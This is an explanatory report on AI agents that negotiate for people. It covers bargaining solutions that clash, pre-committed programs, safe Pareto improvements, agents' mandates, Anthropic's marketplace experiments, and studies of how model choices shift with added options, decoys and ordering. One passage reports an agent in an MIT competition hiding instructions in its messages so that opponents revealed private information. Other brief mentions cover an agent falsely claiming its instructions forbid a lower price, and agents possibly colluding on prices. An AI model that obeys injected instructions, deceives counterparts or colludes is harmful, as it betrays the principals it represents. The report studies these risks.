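With the price floor at 105, a seller's agent that follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution asks for 106.67, and a buyer's agent that follows the Nash solution offers 105. If both keep to their rules, there is no sale and both principals get 0, although the seller would have gained 5 at the buyer's price and the buyer would have gained 3.33 at the seller's. Testing either agent alone would not reveal a fault.

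If we swap the rules, the seller's agent asks for 105 and the buyer's agent is willing to pay 106.67. They will trade, but their rules don't determine the price, which is 105 if the seller's agent speaks first and 106.67 if the buyer's agent does. Speaking first costs 1.67, so each agent has a reason to wait, and the result depends on chance or on which agent is under more pressure to finish.

Without the floor, both rules give 105, and either pair trades immediately. Two agents could therefore complete many ordinary sales before anyone discovered that their standards differ.

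### Normative disagreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "normative disagreement" for this kind of conflict. In its hypothetical example, two companies train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without consulting each other. Each company trains its system to maximise a welfare function, which gives every outcome a single score for the pair as a whole. Normative disagreement arises when the companies have chosen inconsistent functions.

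In their smallest example, two players each choose B or S. They get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. Maximising the sum of the payoffs favours B, by 5 to 4, while maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours S, by 2 to 1. The product of the payoffs is 4 in both cases, but a shared coin toss between the two gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. Three reasonable principles therefore lead to three different recommendations. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also selects the coin toss, because it gives each player three quarters of their best payoff. Agents that follow the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would therefore choose the same outcome in this game, even though they fail to do so under the price floor.

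The players' only difficulty in this game is that they want to coordinate on different outcomes. Neither can gain by choosing differently from the other, so a failure can't come from a temptation to cheat.

Some outcomes are unreasonable under any impartial principle. For example, if the two agreements were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second would have a lower total, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. Agreement is also easier in symmetric games, because impartial principles can all accept a fair coin toss between two mirror-image agreements. Stastny and colleagues therefore locate the problem in asymmetric games. The price floor makes the game asymmetric by removing deals on only one side.

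The paper studies two kinds of learning algorithm. The first, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function, and each learner takes account of how its behaviour affects what the other learns. The second is a form of tit-for-tat. The developer chooses a welfare function and trains one policy that maximises it and another that punishes. The agent cooperates until it detects that its partner has left the cooperative policy, then switches to punishment.

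Tit-for-tat could go wrong when agents follow different standards. In one test environment, a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. They can take a "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and this benefits one agent more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can take a "Disagreement coin". Always taking the Cooperation coins produces the largest total payoff. A welfare function that gives weight to equality would let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a Disagreement coin, but a partner trained to maximise the total may treat this as cheating and punish it.

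Stastny and colleagues report that such algorithms fail to cooperate when there is room for normative disagreement, even though the agents fully know each other's rewards. The experiments use small games without language, so they demonstrate a mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often commercial agents would fail this way.

Their remedy is to make agents norm-adaptive, or able to follow different principles in different circumstances. Each agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and looks for one that its counterpart also accepts. This significantly increased cooperation in the experiments. In the price example, a buyer's agent that accepts both solutions would pay 106.67, and the sale would go ahead.

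However, the seller then has a reason to send an agent that accepts only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and the buyer has a reason to send one that accepts only the Nash solution. Stastny and colleagues conclude that some failures will remain because cooperating reliably trades off against being hard to exploit.

Making the agents more loyal would not solve this problem. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, distinguishes failures of control, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. In a simplified version of their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beachfront road worth 2. If both choose the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both choose the beachfront, each loses 2. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does,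 so both take it and get 3. If they took different roads, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. The passengers therefore do worse on average than they could have, even if each car follows its passenger's preferences exactly.

### Commitments made before the talks

An agent that will never depart from its rule has in effect made a commitment. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) described how AI agents might make commitments that people cannot. In the model, each agent eventually commits to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. The program can take account of the other agent's program.

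The interaction has two phases:

1. Before a time T, each agent can commit to constraints on its program, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. T arrives when both agents know which single program the other has committed to.
2. After T, the programs report their demands and their plans for a breakdown. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, each follows its plan for a breakdown.

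Commitments can be conditional. A buyer's program might offer 105 but accept 106.67 if the seller's program would never take less. The price could then depend on the seller's program even if the feasible set and the disagreement point stay the same.

Many models of bargaining assume that the players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. These models rule out the lost sale, which isn't an equilibrium because either agent would gain by accepting the other's price. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments, that they maximise expected utility or that they share a bargaining solution. Two agents can each make a sensible commitment while uncertain about the other's, then find that the commitments conflict.

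An agent may even choose to stay ignorant of the other side's commitments. If the buyer's agent can't learn what the seller has committed to, the seller gains nothing by rushing to commit to a high price. DiGiovanni points out that staying ignorant is risky, because the other side may try it too.

This seems a more realistic starting point for systems that different companies build. But the model is a qualitative sketch and doesn't predict any price. It also assumes only two agents, fully credible commitments and no private information on either side. Today's shopping agents are far from meeting these assumptions. For example, a seller's agent can easily claim that its instructions forbid any price below 106.67, and the buyer's agent usually has no way to check.

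### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on a standard may still be able to reduce the harm from their disagreement. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the idea in 2022, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, has a research agenda on it.

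Suppose a supplier claims 100 from a customer, and both think the supplier has a 60 per cent chance of winning in court. A lawsuit would cost the supplier 10 and the customer 30. If the talks fail, the supplier can expect to receive 60 − 10 = 50, and the customer can expect to keep 40 − 30 = 10. Their agents commit to bargain as they otherwise would, but to replace any lawsuit with a payment of 60 to the supplier. This changes nothing if the talks succeed, but if they fail, it leaves the supplier 10 better off and the customer 30 better off.

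To settle, the agents have to agree on a forecast of the court's decision, but they don't need a shared idea of fairness. The supplier may insist on 75 and the customer may refuse to pay more than 65. Neither has to give up that position, because the payment of 60 only reproduces what they expect from the court, without the legal costs.

Bargaining exactly as before is the hard part, because under the new arrangement the customer can keep 40 by letting the talks fail. An equal split of the gains from avoiding court would have given the supplier 70 and left the customer 30, so he now has a reason to refuse that settlement. If he is free to refuse it, the supplier loses 10 by joining the arrangement, and she will stay out.

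The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that could prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not joined the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not join. Suppose the supplier demands 75 from every customer because she expects most of them to join, but would have demanded 70 from a customer she knew would refuse. She satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

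Both are consistency conditions, but they conflict with the usual treatment of the disagreement point. The payoffs from failing to agree have risen from (50, 10) to (60, 40). Under bargaining theory, the agreement would normally change in response, but here the agents must act as though the payoffs had not changed. A tester who looked only at the new payoffs would conclude that a customer's agent that settled for 30 had made a mistake, since it could have kept 40 by walking away. The tester would have to know about the earlier arrangement to see that the agent was honouring a commitment.

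Safe Pareto improvements help less with the price floor, because a failed sale doesn't lead to a lawsuit whose result the agents could copy at lower cost. They could name a fallback price, and any price from 105 to just below 110 would be better for both than no sale. But they might disagree about which fallback price to use, which the Center calls the selection problem.

In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues gave conditions under which each agent would choose the same safe improvement. According to the Center, those results depend on assumptions about the agents' beliefs and their ability to verify what other agents would have done in other situations. It also says that one of the algorithms needs reworking because it encourages exploitation. In the Center's experience, which it calls anecdotal, current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas. The approach therefore looks most useful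 for future agents in disputes where a breakdown would be very damaging.

### The agent's mandate

A principal may never have chosen the standard that their agent follows. In French law, the authority that one person gives another to act on their behalf is called a mandate. Article 1984 of the Civil Code and the articles after it have governed mandates since 1804, according to the French technology site Clubic. A person who accepts a mandate can do nothing outside its limits. An AI agent isn't a person, so these rules don't automatically apply to it, but they are a useful guide to what a principal might expect.

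A principal's own preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose a buyer's choices fail property alpha because she picks a one-year contract when offered one-, two- and three-year contracts, but picks the two-year contract when the three-year one is missing. If her agent copies this pattern, a supplier that wants to sell the two-year contract can leave the three-year one off the list. If the agent corrects the pattern, it has to decide which of her choices was the mistake, and it can't tell from the choices alone. A developer that built in one answer would be making that decision for every principal.

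Agency law suggests keeping instructions separate from guesses. In common-law countries, an agent must generally follow lawful instructions even when it thinks they are unwise, and must pass on information it has reason to believe the principal would want. An AI agent that followed the same rules would show the buyer the two choices before the talks and ask which she meant, or whether she had a reason for both, instead of silently correcting what she had told it.

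The case for correcting a preference is much stronger when the agent inferred it than when the principal stated it. If the agent's estimate of what she wants changes whenever an unrelated contract appears, the inconsistency is at least as likely to come from the estimate as from her. Copying her instructions respects her authority, but that doesn't justify preserving the agent's own errors.

The agent also has to decide when to go back to its principal, and the independence conditions can help. If someone removes a contract the agent wasn't going to choose, and the removal reveals nothing new, the agent has no reason to ask again. It should ask if its intended choice disappears, or if the other side proposes a kind of term the mandate doesn't cover, such as a share of future revenue instead of a price.

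The price floor falls between these cases. A buyer who sets a cap of 108 authorises his agent to pay the Kalai-Smorodinsky price of 106.67, but he may not know that a floor raises the price he pays under the agent's standard. The agent would do better to explain the standard at the start than to interrupt him each time the list of options changes. An agent that asks about everything saves its principal little work, and the other side could delay the talks by adding options that prompt more questions.

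In Project Deal, its marketplace for employees' belongings, Anthropic did not let agents consult the people they represented before closing any sale. Anthropic says it does not think agents should be deployed this way in the real world. The agents relied on interviews of less than ten minutes. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that asking him would probably have prevented.

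Anthropic's talks with law firms, first reported in the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026), suggest that it is looking for better rules. According to NDTV Profit's summary, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, the company is also considering how often agents should seek human guidance, and whether they should carry digitally signed documents that verify the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. The account relies on unnamed sources, and Clubic reports that Anthropic declined to comment, so we don't know what norms it will adopt.

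A signed mandate would protect the principal from an agent that exceeds its authority, and it would let the counterpart check what the agent may agree to. But it would also make commitments more credible, including commitments that rule out a deal. If the seller's mandate forbids any price below 106.67 and the buyer's forbids any price above 105, their agents can prove that they are unable to trade. A mandate therefore needs some way for agents to ask their principals to reconsider when their limits conflict.

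These reports also discuss how far an agent should distrust the AI on the other side without becoming "paranoid". Clubic describes an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, which Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed. One of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that led its opponents to reveal private information. An agent's standard offers little protection if a counterpart can rewrite the agent's instructions in this way.

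### One model on both sides

Each of the two agents that failed to trade under the floor used the rule that was better for its own principal. If a developer trained a model to argue for whichever respectable standard favours its client, two copies of that model would fail to trade with each other in the same way.

With a cap of 105 instead of a floor, the Kalai-Smorodinsky price is 103.33 and the Nash price is still 105. The same model would then defend the Nash solution when it represented the seller and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when it represented the buyer. It can always cite a principle, but it has no standard of its own because it picks whichever principle favors its client.

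This is a good reason to require a model to apply the same rule whichever side it represents. Two copies of the model that agree on the facts would then agree on the price. The Nash rule gives the seller 5, and she might object that another developer's agent would have asked for 6.67. But if the buyer's agent will not go above 105, insisting on 6.67 gets her nothing.

Lawyers might object that an advocate should argue for the client and leave fairness to the system. But lawyers generally avoid representing both sides of a contested deal, at least without consent, whereas a popular model will constantly represent both. Separate copies of the model can keep their principals' secrets from each other, which removes part of the conflict. But the developer still shapes both agents' habits, and it may care more about completing deals than about the price either client gets. Principals should at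 least know which rule their agent follows.

Treating buyers and sellers alike is compatible with strong duties to each. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human intermediaries. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

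A company's internal rule doesn't help when its agents negotiate with another company's. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Disagreements about norms would then be most likely between platforms. A common standard could prevent them, but whoever wrote it would influence how buyers and sellers divide their gains across a whole market. According to Clubic, the French competition authority called in July for open standards in agentic commerce, so that no dominant company could set the rules alone. The authority also relayed several firms' concerns that agents negotiating prices with each other might collude.

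### Unequal agents in Anthropic's markets

Even two agents with the same standard may get different results because one negotiates better. Project Deal provides some evidence about this. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then traded in four parallel versions of a marketplace on Slack. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees did not know about this difference until the end.

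The version whose trades the employees carried out used only Opus agents. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. In the mixed versions, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each. Anthropic also compared prices across all four versions for the 161 items that sold at least twice:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Average change in price |
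|---|---|
| As the seller's agent | $2.68 higher |
| As the buyer's agent | $2.45 lower |

These differences matter because the median price was only $12. In the most striking case, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when an Opus agent represented the seller and $38 when a Haiku agent did, although the buyer and seller were the same people.

The participants seemed not to notice. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the two models' deals averaged 4.05 and 4.06. These averages are weak evidence of fairness, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions can also average 4.

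Instructions to bargain aggressively made little difference. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the effect was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay significantly less either.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled experiment, in which employees at six offices exchanged books through Claude agents. Each person had a short chat with Claude about their reading and separately ranked ten books. The agents' rankings, based on the chat, matched their principals' on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Anthropic says that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants. It then reran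 each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

Clubic reports 201 participants. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure that everyone got a book. The cooperative agents were twice as likely to accept a lower-ranked book. Ruthlessness raised an agent's score by 0.02, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12, on what Realtid describes as a scale from 0 to 1.

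According to Clubic, these scores use Claude's ranking of the books. That ranking was often wrong about what people wanted, so an agent that trades one book for another it ranks higher may please its principal only about six times in ten. Stronger agents scored better, but we can't assume their principals enjoyed the books that much more. An agent could also have perfectly consistent preferences over the ten books and still represent its principal badly.

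Both experiments used volunteers from one company and agents from one developer, so they provide little evidence about how agents from rival developers would deal with each other. They also don't show whether the agents respond sensibly when the available deals change. To test IIA, Anthropic would have had to remove unchosen options, but it varied the models and the instructions instead.

The folding bike suggests what such a test might find. In the $65 sale, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. If the marketplace had banned prices below $60, the buyer's agent might have opened at $60, and splitting the difference would have led to $67.50. The ban would then have raised the price even though it still allowed $65. One conversation doesn't establish that the agents habitually split the difference, and Project Deal had no price floors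 with which to check.

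## Option-set dependence measured in language models

Language models often respond differently to the same prompt, so a change in outcome after a change in the options might have another cause. If agents agree on $65 for the folding bike, then on $67.50 after a ban on prices below $60, they might have settled on a different price even without the ban. An agent might also pick a one-year contract from a list today and a two-year contract from the same list tomorrow. Its choice varies, but it may still have fixed odds of picking one over the other, and a tester can measure whether those odds change when the other contracts on the list change.

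### Luce's axiom and softmax

In 1959 Duncan Luce, one of the two theorists behind the example of the diner, proposed a version of independence for choosers of this kind. Each option i has a positive strength vᵢ, and the probability of choosing it from a list S is

P(i | S) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ,

where the sum covers every option j in S. Suppose contracts of one, two and three years have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. From the full list, the agent picks them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Without the three-year contract, the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5. The odds between one and two years are 3 to 2 in both cases.

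The usual rule for random choice in machine learning is softmax, which sets an option's strength to exp(βqᵢ), where qᵢ is the option's value and β controls how strongly the chooser favours better options. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that the exponential follows if there are at least three options, the odds between any two depend only on the difference in their values, and the better one is always more likely. Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an option that is better by d. If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, then ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂), because the odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials.

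A language model also uses softmax to choose each word or part of a word, but its choices among contracts need not satisfy Luce's axiom. The list of contracts is part of the prompt, and the model computes its scores from the whole prompt, so adding a contract can change the scores of the others.

An agent can violate the axiom without contradicting itself. Suppose it thinks that contract a is worth 2 or 5, b is worth 0 or 4, and c is worth exactly 3. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which means it draws one possible value for each contract at random and takes the contract with the highest value. When only a and b are available, the agent chooses a in three of the four equally likely combinations of values, so the odds of a over b are 3 to 1. When c is also available, the agent chooses c instead of a in the combination where a is worth 2 and b is worth 0. It now chooses a in two combinations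 and b in one, so the odds fall to 2 to 1, as Pitis points out.

This agent does satisfy a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option never makes the agent more likely to choose one of the others. Any agent that draws a ranking at random and takes the top available option satisfies regularity, because a contract ranked first on a list is still first when other contracts are removed. Regularity is the natural counterpart of property alpha for random choice, and violating it is much harder to defend than violating Luce's axiom.

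### Red bus, blue bus

Luce's axiom gives odd results when two options are nearly the same. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and people now usually illustrate it with buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take her car or a red bus, and the operator adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, and she is as likely to take the blue bus as the red one. Each option therefore has a probability of 1/3, so she drives a third less often, even though the colour of a bus gives her no reason to drive less.

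Pitis applies the problem to a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Under Luce's axiom, the paraphrases together get about 91 per cent of the probability and the other response gets 9 per cent. If a customer's agent chose this way, a supplier could win most of the customer's business by listing the same contract ten times.

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed another theory, elimination by aspects, in which a person picks a feature, discards the options that lack it, and repeats until one option remains. The person then chooses between the car and buses in general, so the car keeps its probability of 1/2 and each bus gets 1/4. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus double, which violates Luce's axiom, but this is the more sensible response to the clone.

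Pitis discusses a remedy called nested logit, in which the chooser first picks a group of similar options and then an option within it. A parameter r between 0 and 1 sets how much a group's chance of being chosen grows with the number of options in it. The ten paraphrases have a combined 91 per cent chance of being chosen when r is 1, 76 per cent when r is 1/2, and close to 50 per cent as r approaches 0. However, somebody has to sort the options into groups first, which means deciding when two contracts count as the same.

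### The Jev study

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested Luce's axiom on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Its developer, TypeSafe, opened early access on 15 September 2026. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), TypeSafe has not published the architecture and describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM". The results may therefore not carry over to language models in general, although people use Jev for the same choices.

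The researchers registered their hypotheses and froze the test items and analysis code before taking any measurements. They then made 299,463 calls, for $6.79. Jev's task was to sort messages to a bank into 77 kinds of request, messages to a virtual assistant into 150 kinds, and news articles into four topics. For each of 2,500 texts, the researchers took the correct label, A, and the wrong label that Jev found most likely, B. They asked Jev to choose between A and B, then added one of five options:

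- Far: a label from an unrelated subject.
- Random: another label from the same set.
- Near A: the label most similar to the correct one.
- Near B: the label most similar to the wrong one.
- Clone: a paraphrase of B.

The researchers used the log-odds, L = ln(P(A)/P(B)), as their measure. They added a small constant to each probability because Jev rounds to the nearest 0.01 and sometimes returns zero. L is in nats, and a shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A shift of 0.20 nats would raise an even chance to 55 per cent, and a shift of 0.52 nats would raise it to 63 per cent. The researchers averaged L over lists with A before B and lists with B before A to cancel any effect of order. They measured shifts only on the 647 contested texts, where A and B each had a probability of at least 5 per cent.

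#### Separating a shift from noise

Jev often returns slightly different probabilities for identical calls, so the log-odds would appear to move even if the added option had no effect. The researchers therefore ran every list twice and calculated what they call the squared excess:

y = (ΔL)² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2.

ΔL is the measured shift after adding the option, and n₃ and n₂ are the differences between two runs of the three-option list and two runs of the two-option list. Suppose the true shift is δ, and random noise adds variance s₃² to each three-option measurement and s₂² to each two-option measurement. Then (ΔL)² averages δ² + s₃² + s₂². The difference between two runs of the same list contains that list's noise twice, so n₃² averages 2s₃² and n₂² averages 2s₂². Subtracting (n₃² + n₂²)/2 from (ΔL)² therefore leaves δ² on average.

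If the log-odds move by 0.30 on one text and the repeats differ by 0.20 and 0.10, y is 0.09 − 0.025 = 0.065. The researchers averaged y over many texts and took the square root, which gives the typical size of the systematic shift, regardless of direction.

| Added option | Typical shift in nats (bank, assistant) | Average shift towards the correct label | Bank messages where the top choice changed |
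|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.046 | 5.6% |
| Random | 0.20, 0.21 | 0.034 | 5.8% |
| Near A | 0.31, 0.26 | 0.008 | 5.3% |
| Near B | 0.32, 0.24 | 0.099 | 5.4% |
| Clone of B | 0.52, 0.43 | 0.360 | 14.7% |

The run-to-run noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and repeating an identical call changed the top choice about 1 per cent of the time. The far label's effect is the clearest violation of Luce's axiom. Jev gave the label at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, yet it still changed the odds between the other two.

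These shifts hardly affected accuracy, which was 85.5 per cent with two options and between 85.3 and 86.1 per cent with three. They matter more to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves. A shift of up to 0.3 nats in either direction can move a probability of 0.70 to anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, so an agent instructed to accept a contract only above 0.70 might accept or refuse the same contract depending on which other options are listed.

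#### The clone and the long list

Before the researchers added the clone, the correct label, A, had an average probability of 0.656. Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 0.49, while elimination by aspects predicts no change. The probability fell only to 0.640. Elimination by aspects also requires the original B and its paraphrase to split their share equally, but the paraphrase received 0.124 of their combined 0.360, or about a third. The log-odds between A and the original B shifted by 0.365 nats, roughly halfway between the 0 predicted by Luce's axiom and the ln 2 (0.69) predicted by elimination by aspects. Jev thus treats a paraphrase as partly the same option. This shift is the largest in the table but also the easiest to defend, because it serves a principal better than following Luce's axiom exactly would.

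Shifts caused by the length of the list are harder to defend. When the researchers padded the list with labels from unrelated subjects, the typical shift grew from 0.26 nats with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255, the most that Jev accepts. When they added labels from the same set first, the shifts were 0.26, 0.54 and 0.80. The unrelated labels also moved the odds away from the correct label on average, and accuracy over all texts fell from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent.

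*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports an apparently much stronger effect on legal questions. Jev's choices were unstable on about 21 per cent of questions with four options and on 68 to 74 per cent of those with 32. But the two groups contain different questions, and those with 32 options may just be harder. The padding experiment avoids this problem by using the same texts throughout.

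#### Scoring each option alone

The dependence seems to be confined to a question's own options. Packing up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions into the same call changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.001. In a planned test of a remedy, Jev answered a separate yes/no question about each option. The typical shift then fell below 0.02 nats, even with padding up to 128 options. But picking the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than letting Jev choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3 per cent with this method and 84.9 per cent with the list.

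The researchers also ran two smaller models on the contested texts. Kev-4B scores each option separately and divides each score by the total, so it should follow Luce's axiom almost by construction. Its typical shift was only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, and a clone of the wrong label took a large share of probability from the correct one. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, was given the whole list of options in its prompt, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option's name. Its typical shift was 0.70 to 1.10 nats, well above Jev's.

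| Accuracy on contested texts | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 72.9% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| 255 options, unrelated padding | 62.7% | 57.8% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B is slightly more accurate than Jev on the short list and less accurate on the long one. Scoring options separately therefore need not reduce accuracy when there are only two. On a long list, each extra label is another chance for a wrong answer to get a high score by itself, and scoring the options together may help a model reject it. A developer who requires an agent to satisfy Luce's axiom should expect lower accuracy on some tasks.

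Rajput and colleagues tested one version of Jev on one kind of task, with short labels and a known correct answer. Contested texts make up only about a quarter of the total. Claude helped with the study design and analysis code, and a separate Claude instance, not a person, recomputed the main figures. These limitations seem unlikely to have produced the main result, since the shifts appear in all three sets of texts and persist when neutral names such as "Option 37" replace the labels.

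### Decoys

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard experiment on the attraction effect. Some subjects choose between two options, while others choose from a list that also contains a decoy, which is worse than one option, the target, but not the other. Experimenters then compare how often each group picks the target. The near-B label in the Jev study is similar to B but not clearly worse, so it is not this kind of decoy.

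In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), the options are job candidates with two qualifications. Adding a candidate who was worse than the target on both made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more likely to pick the target. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of the compromise effect, favouring the candidate with the most balanced qualifications. The first result is the opposite of what happened with Jev, where an option similar to B took probability away from B. An added contract could therefore help or hurt the one it resembles, perhaps depending on whether the agent treats it as a worse version or a substitute.

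*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated travellers. Each day, a language model judges which routes to use more often, and a fixed formula adjusts each route's probability. When Sun and Li added an inferior toll road, travellers shifted towards the original toll road. The researchers count this in the model's favour because they want to simulate people, who respond to decoys too, but a traveller who wants an agent to choose her route would see it as a fault.

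Decoys may also influence agents that operate websites. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bösch that found the effect in such agents. Among people, the effect can be small outside the laboratory. Devine and colleagues (2025) examined 3.6 million wine purchases at British grocery stores and found that decoys changed preferences by roughly 1 per cent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their results show that a language model can have this fault but are a poor guide to how strongly current models have it.

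### Counting contradictions

When an agent nearly always chooses the same option from the same menu, a tester can examine its choices directly. Each choice shows that the agent ranks the chosen option above every other option on the menu. The strong axiom requires that these comparisons contain no cycle of any length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this axiom to Houthakker, who in 1950 extended Samuelson's weak axiom to chains of comparisons.

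The agent that picked one year from the full menu but two years from the menu of one and two fails the strong axiom as well as property alpha. The Houtman-Maks index can distinguish this agent from one whose choices are mostly contradictory, which a pass or fail verdict can't. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes the index as the largest share of choices that a single ranking can explain. The agent made four choices, and dropping either of the two that conflict leaves three that fit a ranking, so its index is 75 per cent. The index doesn't identify which choice was the mistake. It also counts a contradiction between two nearly equal contracts the same as one that costs the principal a large sum.

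PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* applies the strong axiom to a language model. It is software documentation, not a research paper, and some figures in its prose don't match its tables. The developers tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which also wrote the test cases. They gave it 50 cases in five office tasks, under five sets of instructions. Each case had five possible actions, and the model chose from all ten pairs and from five menus of three.

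| Task | Passed the strong axiom | Reversals caused by a third option |
|---|---|---|
| Routing support tickets | 88% | 3 |
| Handling system alerts | 92% | 2 |
| Moderating content | 82% | 9 |
| Screening job applications | 74% | 15 |
| Approving purchases | 84% | 8 |

These pass rates are far above chance. There are 248,832 ways to answer the 15 menus and only 120 rankings of five actions, so an agent choosing at random would pass about once in 2,000 attempts. The reversals are fairly rare. The design includes 250 menus of three for each task, so the rate for job applications would be about 6 per cent. But PrefGraph reports that only 150 of its 250 combinations of case and instructions had enough data, so the true rate is uncertain.

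Most of the reversals in job applications look like compromises. In one case, the model preferred a phone screen to putting the candidate on hold, but chose the hold when it could also reject the candidate. In content moderation, the model sometimes did the opposite. It preferred removing a post to suspending the user, but chose suspension when it could also approve the post, even though removal was now the middle option. No simple rule about avoiding extremes can explain both patterns.

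Some failures were answers outside the listed options. In severe moderation cases where every listed action was mild, the model sometimes named a harsher one. PrefGraph counts this as a violation, but its developers think it reveals a limit that the model won't cross. The model could also have misread the options.

Randomness explains little of this inconsistency. When the developers raised the model's randomness setting and asked 20 times per menu, only 8 to 12 per cent of menus produced mixed answers. The model usually repeated its choice from a given menu, even where its choices from different menus contradicted one another, so taking the majority answer would not have removed the contradictions.

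### Order and wording

Many experiments on shopping agents change how options are presented but not which options are available. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents running on 17 models chose between two products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to buy a product if it viewed that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. When the two products had equal ratings and prices, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant effect of order. Among 30 people who made the same kind of choice, the effect was 4 points and not statistically significant.

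Cherep and colleagues also treat strong responses to price and ratings as biases. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick was 93 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product, which most principals would want. It is much harder to justify choosing a product because of the order in which the agent opened two web pages. Sales messages fall in between, since a line calling a product an expert publication's top pick could be evidence of quality. When the researchers told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, these messages lost nearly all their effect.

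The order of options affects a model's choice mainly when the options are close in value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented each pair of options in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position twice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one option was better in every respect. The rate was 14 per cent when each option had some advantage, and 42 per cent when the two were equally valuable. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), telling models to ignore position weakened its effect but did not remove it.

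More reasoning does not reliably reduce these effects either. Halimeh and colleagues tested six recent models on 21,600 shopping decisions and found that reasoning made agents less likely to follow a preselected default but more likely to follow a social cue. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that choose software tools. These agents gave empty praise as much weight as claims they could have checked.

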